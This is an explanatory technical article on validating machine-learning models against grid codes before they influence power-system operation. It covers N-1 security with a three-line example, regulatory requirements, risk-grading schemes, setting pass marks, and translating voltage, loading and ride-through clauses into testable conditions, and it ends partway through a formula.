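# Validating machine-learning models against grid codes before they influence power-system operation

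## How grids are kept within limits, and where learned models enter

Validating a machine-learning model against a grid code means gathering evidence, before anyone relies on the model, that acting on its output will keep the power grid within the limits its operator must meet. A grid code is the set of binding technical rules for connecting to and operating a grid; here the term also covers reliability standards. Learned models are programs whose behaviour comes from fitting parameters to data rather than from written rules. Several grid operators already use them for forecasting, and researchers propose them for much of a control room's other work.

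### What a control room does

A transmission grid stores almost no energy, so generation has to match consumption continuously. When generation falls short, the frequency of the alternating current (nominally 50 hertz in Europe, 60 in North America) drops. PJM Interconnection runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia. Its control centre employs reliability engineers, master coordinators, meteorologists, dispatchers and shift supervisors (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024, *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence*). Sensors send such a team data on switch positions, voltages and flows, some of it wrong or missing. A program called a state estimator uses this data to infer the most plausible operating point, meaning the current loads, generation, voltages and switch positions.

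The staff compare that operating point with operating limits, the highest or lowest permitted values of line loading, voltage, frequency and stability margin. An overloaded line heats up and sags, and it short-circuits if it touches a tree. Low voltage can develop into a voltage collapse that blacks out a region, and high voltage breaks down insulation. If frequency falls too far, power stations disconnect to protect their turbines, which worsens the shortage of generation.

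The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) standard *TOP-001-6* requires a transmission operator to monitor its facilities, ensure that a Real-time Assessment is performed at least once every 30 minutes, and start its operating plan when it finds a limit exceeded. A draft of an earlier version, NERC's *Standard TOP-001-3* (2014), defined the assessment as covering both existing conditions and those that would follow a contingency, the sudden loss of a component such as a line, transformer or generator. The assessment is still required when the contingency analysis program, or the whole energy management system, is down, and guidance endorsed by NERC covers how to complete it then.

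### N-1 security in three lines

A single lightning strike can push a grid outside its limits, and power redistributes itself after a component is lost faster than any person can react. Operators therefore have to set up the grid in advance so that it stays within limits after any single credible contingency, a condition called N-1 security.

Suppose three parallel lines carry 500 MW from region A, which has cheap power stations, to city B. Power divides among parallel lines in inverse proportion to their reactance (their opposition to alternating current), regardless of their capacity. Lines 1 and 2 have a reactance of 0.1 and line 3 has 0.2, so they carry 40%, 40% and 20% of the power.

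| | Rating (MW) | All in service | Line 1 lost | Line 3 lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | 350 | 200 | – | 250 |
| Line 2 | 350 | 200 | 333 | 250 |
| Line 3 | 150 | 100 | **167** | – |

With everything in service, no line carries more than 67% of its rating. If line 1 trips, its 200 MW moves to the other two lines and line 3 ends up 11% above its rating. This happens even though the ratings of lines 2 and 3 add up to exactly 500 MW, because line 3 then takes a third of the transfer. The largest N-1 secure transfer is therefore 450 MW, compared with 750 MW if no line ever failed. The operator has to turn generation down by 50 MW at A and up by 50 MW at B, at extra cost, while every line is still within its rating. The secure limit has to be recalculated after each event. Once line 1 has tripped, the loss of line 2 would put the entire transfer on line 3, so the secure transfer drops to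 150 MW until line 1 returns.

Rules differ in how much correction they allow after a contingency. Under *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), the EU's guideline on system operation, the test is whether the grid stays within limits once the operator has taken remedial actions. The regulation also recognises temporary overloads that cause no physical damage within a set time. If line 3 could tolerate 170 MW for twenty minutes and a battery in B could start within ten, 500 MW might pass. The regulation distinguishes an alert state, in which limits hold but the available remedies would not suffice after some listed contingency, from an emergency state, in which the grid has already broken a limit. A missed violation, a case that a model labels safe although a limit is or would be broken, can occur in either state. In the table, it concerns a contingency that has not happened.

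N-1 also has limits, because storms can cause events that are not on the contingency list. During a derecho (a fast-moving band of windstorms) in 2022, PJM faced 16 transmission outages, 10 contingencies and multiple constraints, and told a utility to disconnect load in advance. Walter and colleagues report that PJM's tools suit the typical problem of one contingency and one constraint.

### What each calculation can and cannot show

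Power flow is the calculation of voltages and line flows from loads and generation. The flows in the table come from its DC form, in which the flow on a line is P = (θA − θB)/x, where θA and θB are the voltage angles at the two ends and x is the reactance. This form is linear and fast to solve, but it assumes nominal voltage everywhere and ignores losses. The AC form avoids these simplifications. For a line without resistance, it gives P = VA·VB·sin(θA − θB)/x, where VA and VB are the voltages at the two ends. A companion equation gives reactive power, the part that oscillates between source and load and supports the voltage. Programs solve these nonlinear equations by repeatedly correcting an estimate, usually with the Newton–Raphson method, which may not converge on a solution when the grid is badly stressed.

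The DC form can leave out large effects. If the reactances above are per-unit values on a 100 MVA base and both ends are at nominal voltage, the three lines absorb about 100 megavars of reactive power before line 1 trips, and the remaining two absorb about 170 afterward. If equipment at the two ends cannot supply the extra 70 megavars, voltage falls. The DC calculation cannot show this drop because it has no variable for voltage magnitude.

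Contingency analysis repeats the power-flow calculation for each item on a contingency list. A grid with 5,000 lines and transformers needs 5,000 runs to cover the loss of each one and about 12.5 million to cover the loss of every pair, so operators have to choose which pairs to analyze.

Optimal power flow (OPF) finds the cheapest generator settings that stay within the operating limits. It would send 750 MW across the three lines if demand at B were high enough. Security-constrained OPF, which adds the limits that must hold after each contingency, would send only 450 MW. In both cases the cheapest solution tends to be at or very near a limit, where a small error can make it unsafe.

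All of these describe a grid that has settled. Dynamic simulation tests whether it settles at all, by stepping through the seconds after a fault and solving the generators' equations of motion along with their controls. It can show generators falling out of step, or frequency dipping too far before reserves respond. It takes much more computing per case, and it depends on models of plant and loads that operators may know poorly. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review by the operator that manages 90% of the Texas load, lists learning load behaviour from past disturbances as a possible use of machine learning.

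Anyone testing a learned model must choose one of these programs as the reference simulator, whose answers are treated as correct. That choice limits which errors the test can find. For example, a model can match DC power flow perfectly without its voltages being checked, because DC power flow does not calculate voltage magnitudes.

### Who writes and enforces the rules

Connection codes bind equipment owners and specify, for instance, how deep a voltage dip a wind farm must ride through without disconnecting. Operating rules bind those who run the grid from day to day. Reliability standards set results that operators must achieve and the evidence that an auditor may ask for.

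In North America, NERC writes the reliability standards, and in the United States the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) rules on them. TOP-001-6 lists the possible enforcers as NERC, the Regional Entity, or another body that a government authority designates. Canadian provinces have their own procedures. British Columbia, for example, attached its version of NERC's *Standard TOP-001-3* to a provincial order. Individual grid owners and operators write most connection requirements and detailed operating procedures, under regulatory oversight. PJM's are spread across several manuals, a tariff and an operating agreement.

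The EU puts most of this into directly binding law. The Commission issued connection regulations for generators, demand and high-voltage direct-current links in 2016, and the system operation guideline in 2017. The guideline serves much the same purpose as a reliability standard. Its articles, listed in *System Operations* by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, include security limits, contingency lists and contingency analysis. ACER, the agency for cooperation between energy regulators, settles common methods, such as the *Methodology for coordinating operational security analysis* (2019), and has proposed changes to the guideline in *Annex 3* (2025). National regulators enforce the rules.

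Great Britain kept a version of the European Commission regulation when the UK left the EU, and the UK now amends it separately. The National Energy System Operator maintains the Grid Code, which covers both connection and operation. The Security and Quality of Supply Standard sets which losses the system must withstand. The regulator, Ofgem, approves changes and enforces compliance through licences.

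TOP-001-6 does not require particular software for the half-hourly assessment. As evidence of compliance, it suggests dated logs or checklists. These records can confirm that an assessment took place but not that it was correct, so showing that a learned tool is accurate enough requires separate evidence.

### Where learned models enter

Such tools appeal partly because they could help control-room operators, whose job demands more and more attention, knowledge and abstract reasoning, according to the American Public Power Association's summary of a NERC white paper. A learned model can influence that job in several ways, and the operators' own accounts show how far each has developed.

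The best-established use of learned models is in forecasts that set reserves, the spare capacity that operators hold for surprises. AEMO, the Australian operator, uses a learned Forecast Uncertainty Measure based on weather, time of day and historical data. ISON's *Artificial Intelligence in Power Systems* (2024), a brief from a meeting of six system operators, explains that the measure's estimate overrides the traditional N-2 rule (cover for two losses) if it indicates more uncertainty. On that description, a bad estimate can waste money but cannot push reserves below the level set by the N-2 rule. ERCOT runs learned forecasts of battery charge and of large flexible loads up to a week ahead, inside a tool that staff use to analyse problems in the market. Forecasts are exposed to distribution shift, in which conditions in use differ from those the model learned from. For example, weekday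 peak demand in PJM's area fell by 10.4% on average between March and May 2020, under pandemic restrictions.

A screen decides which contingencies get a full study. Its mistakes are hard to catch because a contingency it drops never reaches the calculation that would have exposed the danger. In the example, a screen that ranked outages by the lost line's loading relative to its rating would put line 3 first, although line 3 is the only one of the three whose loss does no harm. ISON lists rapid contingency analysis as a research area, not a current use. Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory says in POWER Magazine's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that plausible scenarios can run into the billions, while operators analyse only a few. His laboratory's GridSearch system screens thousands of possible connection points for new loads such as data centres, according to R&D World's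 *As U.S. power demand surges, Brookhaven taps AWS*, but this is a planning task.

An OPF surrogate is a learned model that quickly approximates the result of the slow search. ERCOT says its security-constrained OPF takes so long that it has to limit the scope of its real-time studies, but it lists learned acceleration only as a potential use. In *GENCO*, Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues (2026) present a neural network that solves OPF up to 81 times faster than the conventional solver IPOPT, and they also tried it on measurements from the Hydro-Québec grid. They note in their review of the field that training penalties make answers more likely to respect the limits but don't guarantee it, and that designs that do guarantee it need more computing. Even a small error can hide a violation. In the three-line example, losing line 1 at a transfer of 460 MW would put 153 MW on line 3, but a surrogate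 that is 3% too low would give 149 MW and miss the violation.

A switching agent changes the topology (which lines and busbars connect to which) to steer power away from an overload. Each action changes the grid that the next one acts on. ISON again lists topology optimisation as under research. PJM has tested a related clustering method that generates options for which distribution feeders to disconnect in an emergency. Although the tests succeeded, an internal discussion suggested that an operator would still have to verify each plan before issuing it.

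A learned controller inside a wind farm or battery could act within a fraction of a second without human involvement, and the grid operator would see only its effect at the connection point. ERCOT's list of possible industry applications includes reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) for controlling small distributed resources, voltage and frequency, but its table of potential applications at ERCOT does not include these controllers.

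Language-model assistants influence grid operation through the people who read their output. PJM piloted a chatbot over its public manuals, tariff and operating agreement for several months and found it imperfect but promising. Some of the operators in ISON's brief have built assistants for desk procedures and protocols. ERCOT's review envisages language models recommending load shedding during emergencies, but warns that their probabilistic nature limits their reliability in critical applications. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* reports that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services plan to test assistance for operators in the laboratory's control-room facility.

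In accounts from late 2026, deployed models are still used mostly for forecasting and paperwork, while models that would judge or enforce limits directly remain mostly in research. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, PJM's chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), names one tool in use, HyperQ, which reviews applications to connect to the grid, and says PJM is not talking about autonomous operation. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reports that ERCOT is working with MIT on machine learning for interconnection planning. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) finds utilities applying AI to demand forecasts and maintenance priorities, and quotes an expert who said most "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". These accounts are all self-description or trade reporting, and unadvertised tools may well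 be in use.

### Testing something that has no specification

*A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (2024), co-written by Antoine Marot of the French operator RTE, draws on a survey of 110 experts. It concludes that operators' research environments must change to speed up development without reducing testing quality and safety. One difficulty is that the usual way of testing software does not work in this setting.

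A conventional power-flow program is specified by equations, so a tester can substitute its answer back into them and check that power balances at every node. The tester can also read the code and write a test for each branch, and a pass on one case is fair evidence about others that follow the same path. A trained network has no such paths to read. Its behaviour depends on a large set of fitted numbers, and the closest thing it has to a specification is its training data, together with a score that usually rewards being close on average. A correct answer at 440 MW therefore gives no reason to expect a correct one at 460 MW. Walter and colleagues attribute the problem to the lack of "discrete code that produces deterministic outputs", which is not quite right, since a fixed network normally returns the same output for the same input.

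Engineers can check many model outputs against physics, even when nobody can specify how to produce those outputs. For example, they can check a proposed dispatch by running an AC power flow. This is practical for one dispatch, but checking a screening model this way would mean running the full set of cases that the screen is meant to avoid. A forecast can be checked only once the hour it predicts has arrived.

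Conventional solvers also tend to fail visibly, because the program stops and reports the failure when the iteration finds no solution. Puech and colleagues consider it an advantage that their network returns a good estimate of the grid's state even when the standard estimator does not converge. For validation, this is both a benefit and a drawback, since an answer now appears where there used to be a warning. They also note that neural solvers can perform substantially worse when load, topology or measurements shift outside the conditions they were trained on, whereas the weaknesses of classical methods are mainly numerical.

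Engineers often use "verification" and "validation" loosely, but the difference matters here. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in the input domain, the stated range of grid conditions. For a surrogate of the three lines, the property might be that it outputs "unsafe" for every transfer from 0 to 600 MW at which losing line 1 would put more than 150 MW on line 3. A proof covers every transfer in that range, which no finite set of tests can do, and a failed attempt may turn up a counterexample, a transfer at which the property fails. Validation is all the evidence that the model is fit for its stated use. That evidence can include proofs, tests against a reference simulator, checks on the incoming data and trials with the people who will act on the output. Suppose the proof succeeds, but hot weather later cuts the rating of line 3 to 130 MW,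 which lowers the highest secure transfer to 390 MW. The proof is still correct because it assumed a 150 MW limit, but the surrogate classifies a 420 MW transfer as safe even though losing line 1 would now overload line 3.

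## Deciding what the model may influence and what evidence that requires

Nobody can judge whether a model is fit for its use until that use is written down. A one-page description is usually enough. It should state the model's output, the decision that output affects, who can overrule it and how quickly, and the worst that could happen if the output is wrong.

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, has published a form that covers most of this. In *Cognito Framework Workbook*, Jones, Stewart and colleagues (2026) ask utilities what the AI decides, what remains with human operators, when the system should stop and alert a person, and what state operations would be in if it failed completely. A model that keeps running but gives wrong answers is often harder to catch than one that fails completely, because people notice a complete failure. The workbook has separate questions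 about wrong and late outputs.

In the earlier example of three lines between region A and city B, a surrogate could estimate what each surviving line would carry after the loss of any one of them. Its role statement might specify that it labels the present transfer safe or unsafe every five minutes, that the shift engineer uses the label when deciding whether to raise the transfer, and that she has ten minutes to overrule it. The statement should also list exclusions, such as that the model does not set line ratings and that nobody uses it while a line is already out.

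The worst consequence is harder to trace. Suppose the model labels a 500 MW transfer safe and line 1 trips, which overloads line 3 by 11%. If line 3 trips too, line 2 has to carry the full 500 MW against a rating of 350 MW, and once line 2 trips, the city loses everything it was importing. The stated worst case should therefore be the loss of all imports, not the overload on line 3.

### One model in three roles

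The same surrogate, with the same parameters, could enter the control room in several ways.

| Role | What stands between a wrong output and the grid | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Display only: the label appears beside the regular contingency analysis | The full analysis, on which staff still base the decision | Comparison with the reference simulator; a check that bad input data shows up on screen; logs showing that staff still run and read the full analysis |
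| Recommendation: the model proposes a new transfer, and the engineer accepts or rejects it | One person with ten minutes | The simulator and data checks, plus the rate of missed violations close to the limit and trials in which engineers receive wrong advice |
| Automatic action: the model changes generation at A and B itself | Only the automatic checks around it | The simulator and data checks and a much lower miss rate, plus tests over sequences of actions, a safe fallback and a working manual override |

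To see how far the requirement moves between roles, suppose the operator assesses the transfer every half-hour, 17,520 times a year, and finds it above the secure limit on 2% of those occasions, or about 350. If the model misses a fraction m of these violations, and people or other programs catch a fraction c of its misses, then about 350 × m × (1 − c) get through each year. Suppose the operator will accept one in ten years. (Each one leaves the grid exposed, and the overload follows only if line 1 trips before anyone notices.)

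When action is automatic with no other check, c is zero and the model may miss at most 1 violation in 3,500. The limit rises to 1 in 350 if engineers catch nine out of ten misses, and to 1 in 1,750 if they catch half. In the display-only role, the full analysis should catch nearly every miss, so security hardly depends on m.

That holds only while people use the model as the role statement describes. If the label is right for months and engineers start skipping the full analysis whenever it shows "safe", the model has taken on a bigger role even though its code has not changed. Permissions can prevent part of this, since a model without write access cannot change a generator's output, but they cannot make engineers consult the full analysis.

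### Schemes for grading uses

Several research bodies have tried to sort uses by risk so that each utility does not have to argue every case from scratch. The most complete scheme is COGNITO, the framework behind the Idaho workbook. Its catalogue places uses at four consequence levels. Jones and colleagues rate grid forecasting as moderate, power-flow and interconnection analysis as high, and autonomous real-time control as highest. The ratings depend in large part on how much time people have to intervene. They can correct a forecast hours before it matters, but they cannot review a protection decision that takes milliseconds.

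A utility then scores its own project from 0 to 5 on nine kinds of consequence, such as lost load, injury and cost, and adds up the scores. A total of 15 or less counts as low risk, and only medium and high totals require the deeper analysis of failure modes. Adding the scores can hide a severe danger, because a project with 5 for customers lost, 5 for outage duration, 5 for safety and 0 for everything else would total 15 and count as low risk. In practice a long blackout would also score on cost and reputation, but it would be safer to let a single 5 for safety trigger the deeper analysis, whatever the total.

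Idaho National Laboratory's *COGNITO* website now runs the whole process and exports a report with risk scores and suggested controls. It has no mandatory checklist, and the workbook lets the utility choose the target values.

*SAFERai.power*, from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), is more ambitious and much less finished. It describes four levels of autonomy: advisory systems, supervised action, guarded autonomy and exceptional autonomous use. Safeguards grow stronger as the consequences, system access and authority to change settings increase. It is unclear from the names alone whether a recommendation that an engineer accepts with one click is advice or supervised action, and the table above suggests that this distinction matters a great deal.

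The main document in EPRI's scheme is an AI System Risk File. It records the model's purpose, data sources, limitations, human oversight, test results, conditions of deployment, monitoring, incidents, and the events that should trigger a new assessment. EPRI also separates the provider's evidence from the deployer's, which is probably its most useful idea for grid work. A vendor could show that the surrogate is accurate for a 150 MW rating on line 3, but only the utility knows when hot weather lowers that rating and whether anyone gives the model the new value.

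Most of this is still a plan. EPRI's two-year roadmap schedules version 1.0 for months 13 to 18 and the full open-source toolkit for 2028. T&D World reports more than 25 founding members, including NERC, PJM and MISO (the grid operator for much of the central United States). With that membership, the templates could become common practice even if no rule requires them.

*AI systems in the energy sector*, a June 2026 journal article by Heymann, Huang and colleagues, with co-authors from RTE and EPRI, ranks AI systems by risk. The ranking uses seven yes-or-no questions about each system: whether it uses data reported by people, real-time data or privacy-sensitive data, whether it is a black box, whether it updates itself, whether it runs automatically, and whether it could do harm beyond a local area. Every pair of systems is compared on each question. A system gains when it avoids a risk that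 the other has and loses in the opposite case, and the average gives a net score between −1 (riskiest) and 1 (safest).

The article scores six systems this way. With equal weights, a tool that explains supply shortages in simulations scored 0.46, a demand forecaster 0.29 and an assistant for connection requests 0.11. The published table shows the forecaster's score as negative, but its scores on the seven questions average +0.29. Automated grid control came last at −0.40. A model that judges whether the grid would survive a fault tied at −0.23 with one that estimates electricity savings from smart-meter data, although, according to the article, the savings model is not expected to cause direct harm.

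The tie follows from the method. With six systems and equal weights, the formula reduces to (6k − 20)/35, where k is the number of risks a system avoids and 20 is the total avoided by all six, so the ranking counts yes answers. Heymann and colleagues chose the method partly because it should stop a good answer on one question from fully cancelling a bad one on another. Yes/no answers remove that protection because they make the net score a weighted sum. Using weights from six experts helps, since five of them gave wide-area harm the highest weight. In simulations with varied weights, the fault model usually ranked as riskier than the savings model.

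The article gives a complete method that a company could use now to decide which of its models to examine first. By design, it sets no cut-off and does not specify what evidence each rank requires.

### What the law requires today

All three schemes are voluntary. In North America, no NERC reliability standard appears to single out learned models. TOP-001-6 applies regardless of which program the operator uses. The NERC standards that Jones and colleagues cite for AI controls are cybersecurity rules covering areas such as network perimeters, monitoring, incident response and suppliers. A model could satisfy all of them and still be wrong about line 3. According to the American Public Power Association's summary of NERC's white paper on AI, NERC's position is that the operator should have the final input. The white paper is guidance, so departing from it is not in itself a violation.

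The EU's AI Act is binding and sets heavier duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Blasi Casagran (2026) and the law firm Pinsent Masons both describe AI in critical infrastructure as high-risk, but the Act's wording is narrower. The high-risk class covers AI intended as a safety component in the supply of electricity, so a utility's billing assistant would fall outside it. Heymann and colleagues list human oversight, extensive documentation and certification among the duties for high-risk systems.

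Those duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Whether a screening model or an OPF surrogate is a safety component is debatable. Heymann and colleagues roughly translate the term to mean a system that uses real-time data, runs automatically and could do harm beyond a local area. By their assessment, only the fault model and automated control meet all three conditions. This reading would let a company remove the same model from the high-risk class by having a person click "accept". The company would also have a financial reason to do so, since an earlier study cited by Heymann and colleagues put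 compliance costs at up to €200 million per country. They expect regulators to rely on companies' own declarations and warn that some companies may prefer not to declare everything. A reviewer should therefore compare the role statement with the model's actual permissions and with what staff do on shift.

Great Britain has no equivalent law for the sector. Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2025) offers good practice on governance, risk and skills, and says the existing regulatory framework is appropriate for AI. Licence conditions therefore still bind a company that uses a learned model. Ofgem accepts that AI systems "cannot be fully tested, nor completely explained", and it has not ruled out further measures.

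### Setting the pass mark before the test

None of these rules or schemes gives a number, so the utility has to choose one, and it should do so before anyone sees results. Jones and colleagues ask for success thresholds to govern the move from pilot to production, which the COGNITO website justifies as a way to avoid endless pilots. There is also a statistical reason to set the thresholds in advance.

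A team that chooses its measure after seeing the results can usually find one on which the model passes. In the three-line example, where 2% of cases are unsafe, a model that labels every case safe is right 98% of the time but misses every violation. Repeated attempts can also let a flawed model pass. A model that misses 1% of violations on average has a 37% chance of missing none in a test of 100. If the team trains five equally flawed versions and tests each on 100 new violations, there is a 90% chance that at least one version misses none. Before testing, the utility should therefore record and date the measure, the pass mark, the input domain, the reference simulator and the permitted number of attempts.

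The pass mark should be based on the consequence of a miss, as the 1 in 3,500 was above, but it should also take into account how well the current method performs. Jones and colleagues include an optional section on the risk of not using the AI. If engineers now study a short list of contingencies and miss 1 violation in 100, rejecting a model that misses 1 in 300 could leave the grid less secure, unless the model's misses are more dangerous.

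A pass mark set early can also turn out to be badly chosen, because the team learns which errors matter as it works. Changing the mark is reasonable if the team records why and then tests on cases that nobody has used yet.

### Whether advice needs less proof

Many developers and operators would start with an advisory role because they think a weaker model is acceptable if a person can reject its advice. Heymann and colleagues think full automation of grid control will probably be hard to deploy and consider an assistant more feasible. NERC's position on final input also supports an advisory role. If engineers actually catch nine out of ten violations that the model misses, the model can be allowed to miss ten times as many as it could under automatic action.

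But the value of c is the weak point. ERCOT presents machine-learning decision support as a way to decide faster in critical moments, but engineers have the least time to check in those moments. Operators under time pressure tend to follow advice, and Jones and colleagues list over-reliance among the risks a utility should assess.

Missed violations are also the errors a person is least likely to catch. An engineer has a reason to double-check a false alarm, because she would have to take costly action in response. She has no such reason to check a false "safe", which only the full study would expose. Even an engineer who reliably rejects bad proposals may therefore have a c close to zero for the errors that matter most.

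COGNITO's catalogue cautiously places language models that recommend actions to control-room staff during complex events at the highest consequence level, in the same entry as fully autonomous systems. The stated reason is that such control operates without human oversight. This does not fit a model that only gives advice, but the placement is defensible when the operator has neither the time nor the means to check that advice.

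An advisory role should lower the burden of proof only to the extent that engineers have been shown to catch the model's errors. A utility can measure this by inserting false "safe" labels into training-simulator sessions, under the time limit in the role statement, and counting how many the engineers find. Until the utility has done so, the prudent value for c is zero, which means a recommendation has to meet the same 1 in 3,500 standard as automatic action.

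## Turning grid-code clauses into tests

A team can check a model against a target such as 1 missed violation in 3,500 only after defining a violation precisely enough for a program to count. Grid codes supply the definitions, but they are written for people, who fill gaps from experience. To turn a clause into a test, the team has to decide which quantity to check, where on the grid, against what limit, for how long and under which conditions. If any of this is left open, two competent engineers can write tests that give different results for the same operating point.

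### What each clause binds

| What the clause binds | Example | What a program checks | Learned models that can break it directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the grid | Flows and voltages stay within limits, now and after each listed contingency | An inequality at every line and busbar | Models that change the grid themselves, such as an automatic dispatch model or switching agent |
| Equipment | A wind farm stays connected through a short voltage dip | The plant's response to a voltage or frequency trace | A controller inside the plant |
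| The operator's process | Contingency analysis at fixed intervals | Time stamps, coverage and quality flags in the logs | A tool that does some or all of the analysis |

Using a surrogate can put an operator in breach of a process clause even if the surrogate never misses a violation. This differs from wrongly labelling a transfer safe, which can overload a line only if an engineer acts on the label. The European Commission's Regulation (EU) 2017/1485 requires operators to run contingency analysis at least every 15 minutes and to assess the risks after simulating each contingency on their list. If a learned screen drops nine-tenths of the list, the operator has simulated only the remainder, unless a neural network's estimate counts as a simulation. The regulation does not settle that point, so an operator should ask its regulator before relying on such a screen.

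Under Article 18, a grid also enters the emergency state if a failure makes the tools for security analysis unavailable for more than 30 minutes, even if every line is lightly loaded. If a learned model replaces the conventional program without a fallback, an outage of the model lasting that long could therefore put the grid in the emergency state.

In North America, NERC's IRO-008 sets the same half-hourly interval for reliability coordinators, who oversee wider areas, as TOP-001-6 sets for operators. TOP-010 and IRO-018 also require operators and coordinators to have criteria for judging the quality of the analysis behind each assessment, a way to indicate that quality, and actions to take when it is poor. A neural network's poor results don't show up as a failure to converge, so it needs another indicator of quality, such as the power imbalance left at each node when its answer is substituted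 into the power-flow equations.

The assessment interval also affects the pass mark. An operator that assesses the three-line transfer every 15 minutes instead of every half-hour encounters about 700 violations a year instead of 350. With no other check, the model would then need a miss rate of no more than 1 in 7,000 to miss at most one violation in ten years.

### Line loading after a contingency

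Article 32 of the same regulation requires power flows to stay within operating limits in the normal state and after any contingency on the list. As a condition, this becomes:

I(ℓ, c) ≤ R(ℓ) for every contingency c on the list, and every line ℓ still in service

Here I is the current on the line, R is its rating, and the list includes the case in which nothing has failed. The three-line grid gives nine inequalities, three with everything in service and two for each of the three outages. A grid with 5,000 lines and transformers gives 25 million for each operating point, and a single violation is enough to fail the test.

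The regulation sets thermal limits on current, whereas many learned models predict megawatts. Suppose line 3 carries 145 MW and 40 megavars after an outage, and the voltage has dropped to 95% of nominal. The line passes a check that compares megawatts with its 150 MVA rating, but its current is what 158 MVA would draw at nominal voltage, more than 5% above the limit.

Article 32 also accepts a temporary overload if the operator has prepared a remedial action that it can complete before the permitted time runs out. The test then has two parts: the current just after the contingency must stay below a higher, temporary rating, and the current after the remedial action must fall below the normal one. In the earlier battery example, a 500 MW transfer passes the first part because line 3 can carry 167 MW until the battery starts. It passes the second part only if the battery can supply 50 MW, which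 cuts the transfer to 450 MW. With only 40 MW available, line 3 would remain at 153 MW, above its normal rating. Because the same transfer can pass or fail depending on the battery's state, a model needs that state as an input to classify the transfer correctly in both cases.

The regulation is unclear about whether corrective action counts. Its definition of the normal state takes available remedial actions into account, but its definition of the N-1 criterion does not mention them. Article 35 exempts operators from the criterion during switching and while they prepare and activate remedial actions. It also exempts them where the consequences stay local, unless a member state decides otherwise. If a blackout in B would not spread beyond the operator's area, this last exemption could cover the whole three-line example. A literal test would then classify a 500 MW transfer as compliant even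 with no battery. It is safer to test the model against the strict condition and record separately whether an exemption applies.

NERC's FAC-011 is similar to Article 32. After a single contingency, the flow may exceed a line's normal rating but not its highest emergency rating, and operators must be able to bring it back down within the time the emergency rating allows.

### A voltage band with time limits

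The voltage annex of the European Commission's regulation gives its ranges in per unit, as fractions of a base voltage that each operator defines. In Continental Europe, the range is 0.90 to 1.118 for connection points between 110 and 300 kV, and 0.90 to 1.05 for those between 300 and 400 kV. The upper limit of 1.05 is 420 kV on a 400 kV base but 399 kV on a 380 kV base, so a test that uses the wrong base can set the limit off by 21 kV. There are also national exceptions. If the Spanish operator requires generators to stay connected up to 1.0875 without a time limit, the operator must take that wider range into account.

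For a snapshot, the test is a simple pair of inequalities at each connection point. But operators may agree wider ranges for limited times, and Article 29 requires them to restore an abnormal voltage within periods set elsewhere, including in the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/631* (2016), the connection code for generators. Suppose a voltage may stay between 0.85 and 0.90 for up to 60 minutes. In plain words, the voltage must never fall below 0.85, and whenever it falls below 0.90 it must return within the hour. In temporal logic, a notation for conditions on signals over time, this is:

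G(v ≥ 0.85) ∧ G(v < 0.90 → F[0,60] v ≥ 0.90)

In the formula, G means "at all times", F[0,60] means "at some moment in the next 60 minutes", and the arrow means "implies". A program can evaluate the formula on any recorded or simulated voltage trace and compute how close the trace came to failing. A single snapshot showing 0.89 is not enough to determine a pass or fail, because the result depends on how long the voltage has been low. A team whose model predicts single operating points should either require every predicted voltage to be at least 0.90 or simulate the minutes that follow.

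The formula also restarts the clock whenever the voltage recovers, so the voltage can stay low for 59 minutes, recover for one minute and then drop for another 59 without failing the test. If the team is concerned about equipment heating, it may need to limit the total time below 0.90 within some longer window.

Frequency clauses are easier to turn into tests because the regulation gives all the numbers. In Continental Europe, the alert state begins if frequency stays more than 0.1 Hz from nominal for longer than 5 minutes, or more than 0.05 Hz from nominal for longer than 15 minutes.

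Errors can enter even a short list of time limits when it is turned into a test. *A Unified Power-Grid Representation for Reuse Across Network Structures and Computational Tasks* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) labels a simulated fault unstable if any voltage exceeds 1.2 per unit for more than 0.02 seconds, 1.3 for more than 0.1 seconds, or 1.4 for more than 0.5 seconds. Any voltage that meets the second or third condition also meets the first, so those two conditions never change the label. The durations are probably in reverse order, since equipment normally tolerates a higher voltage for less time. If the labelling program uses the same order, it is too cautious and will label some acceptable faults unstable, and a model trained on its labels would learn the same mistake.

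### A ride-through curve

A short circuit makes the voltage nearby collapse until protection disconnects the faulty line. If wind farms and other plants also disconnect, the grid loses generation when it is weakest. Article 14 of the EU connection code, as published on EUR-Lex, therefore requires each grid operator to set a curve of voltage against time. As long as the voltage at the connection point stays above the curve, the plant must remain connected and keep operating stably. This version of the rule covers symmetrical faults, which affect all three phases equally, except those inside the plant.

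The operator picks the curve's parameters from permitted ranges. For plants such as wind and solar farms, the lowest voltage lies between 0.05 and 0.15 per unit, the fault normally clears after 0.14 to 0.15 seconds, and the curve reaches 0.85 after 1.5 to 3 seconds. One permitted choice, with t as the time in seconds since the fault began, is:

- e(t) = 0.15 until 0.15 seconds
- e(t) = 0.15 + 0.70 × (t − 0.15)/1.35 from then until 1.5 seconds
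- e(t) = 0.85 afterward

Suppose a fault holds the voltage at 0.20 for 0.3 seconds, and the voltage then recovers to 0.90. The curve passes 0.20 at about 0.25 seconds, so the plant may disconnect from that moment. If the operator had set the recovery to 3 seconds, the curve would have reached only 0.19 when the fault ended, and the plant would have to stay connected. A learned controller that passes under one operator's curve can therefore fail under another's, even though both curves follow the same regulation.

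The condition links two signals: the voltage and whether the plant is connected. A tempting translation is "if the voltage stays above the curve throughout, the plant stays connected throughout". This lets a bad controller excuse itself. If the plant trips at 0.1 seconds, the loss of its support may drag the voltage below the curve a moment later, so the "if" part is false and the test passes. The correct condition is:

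connected W (v < e)

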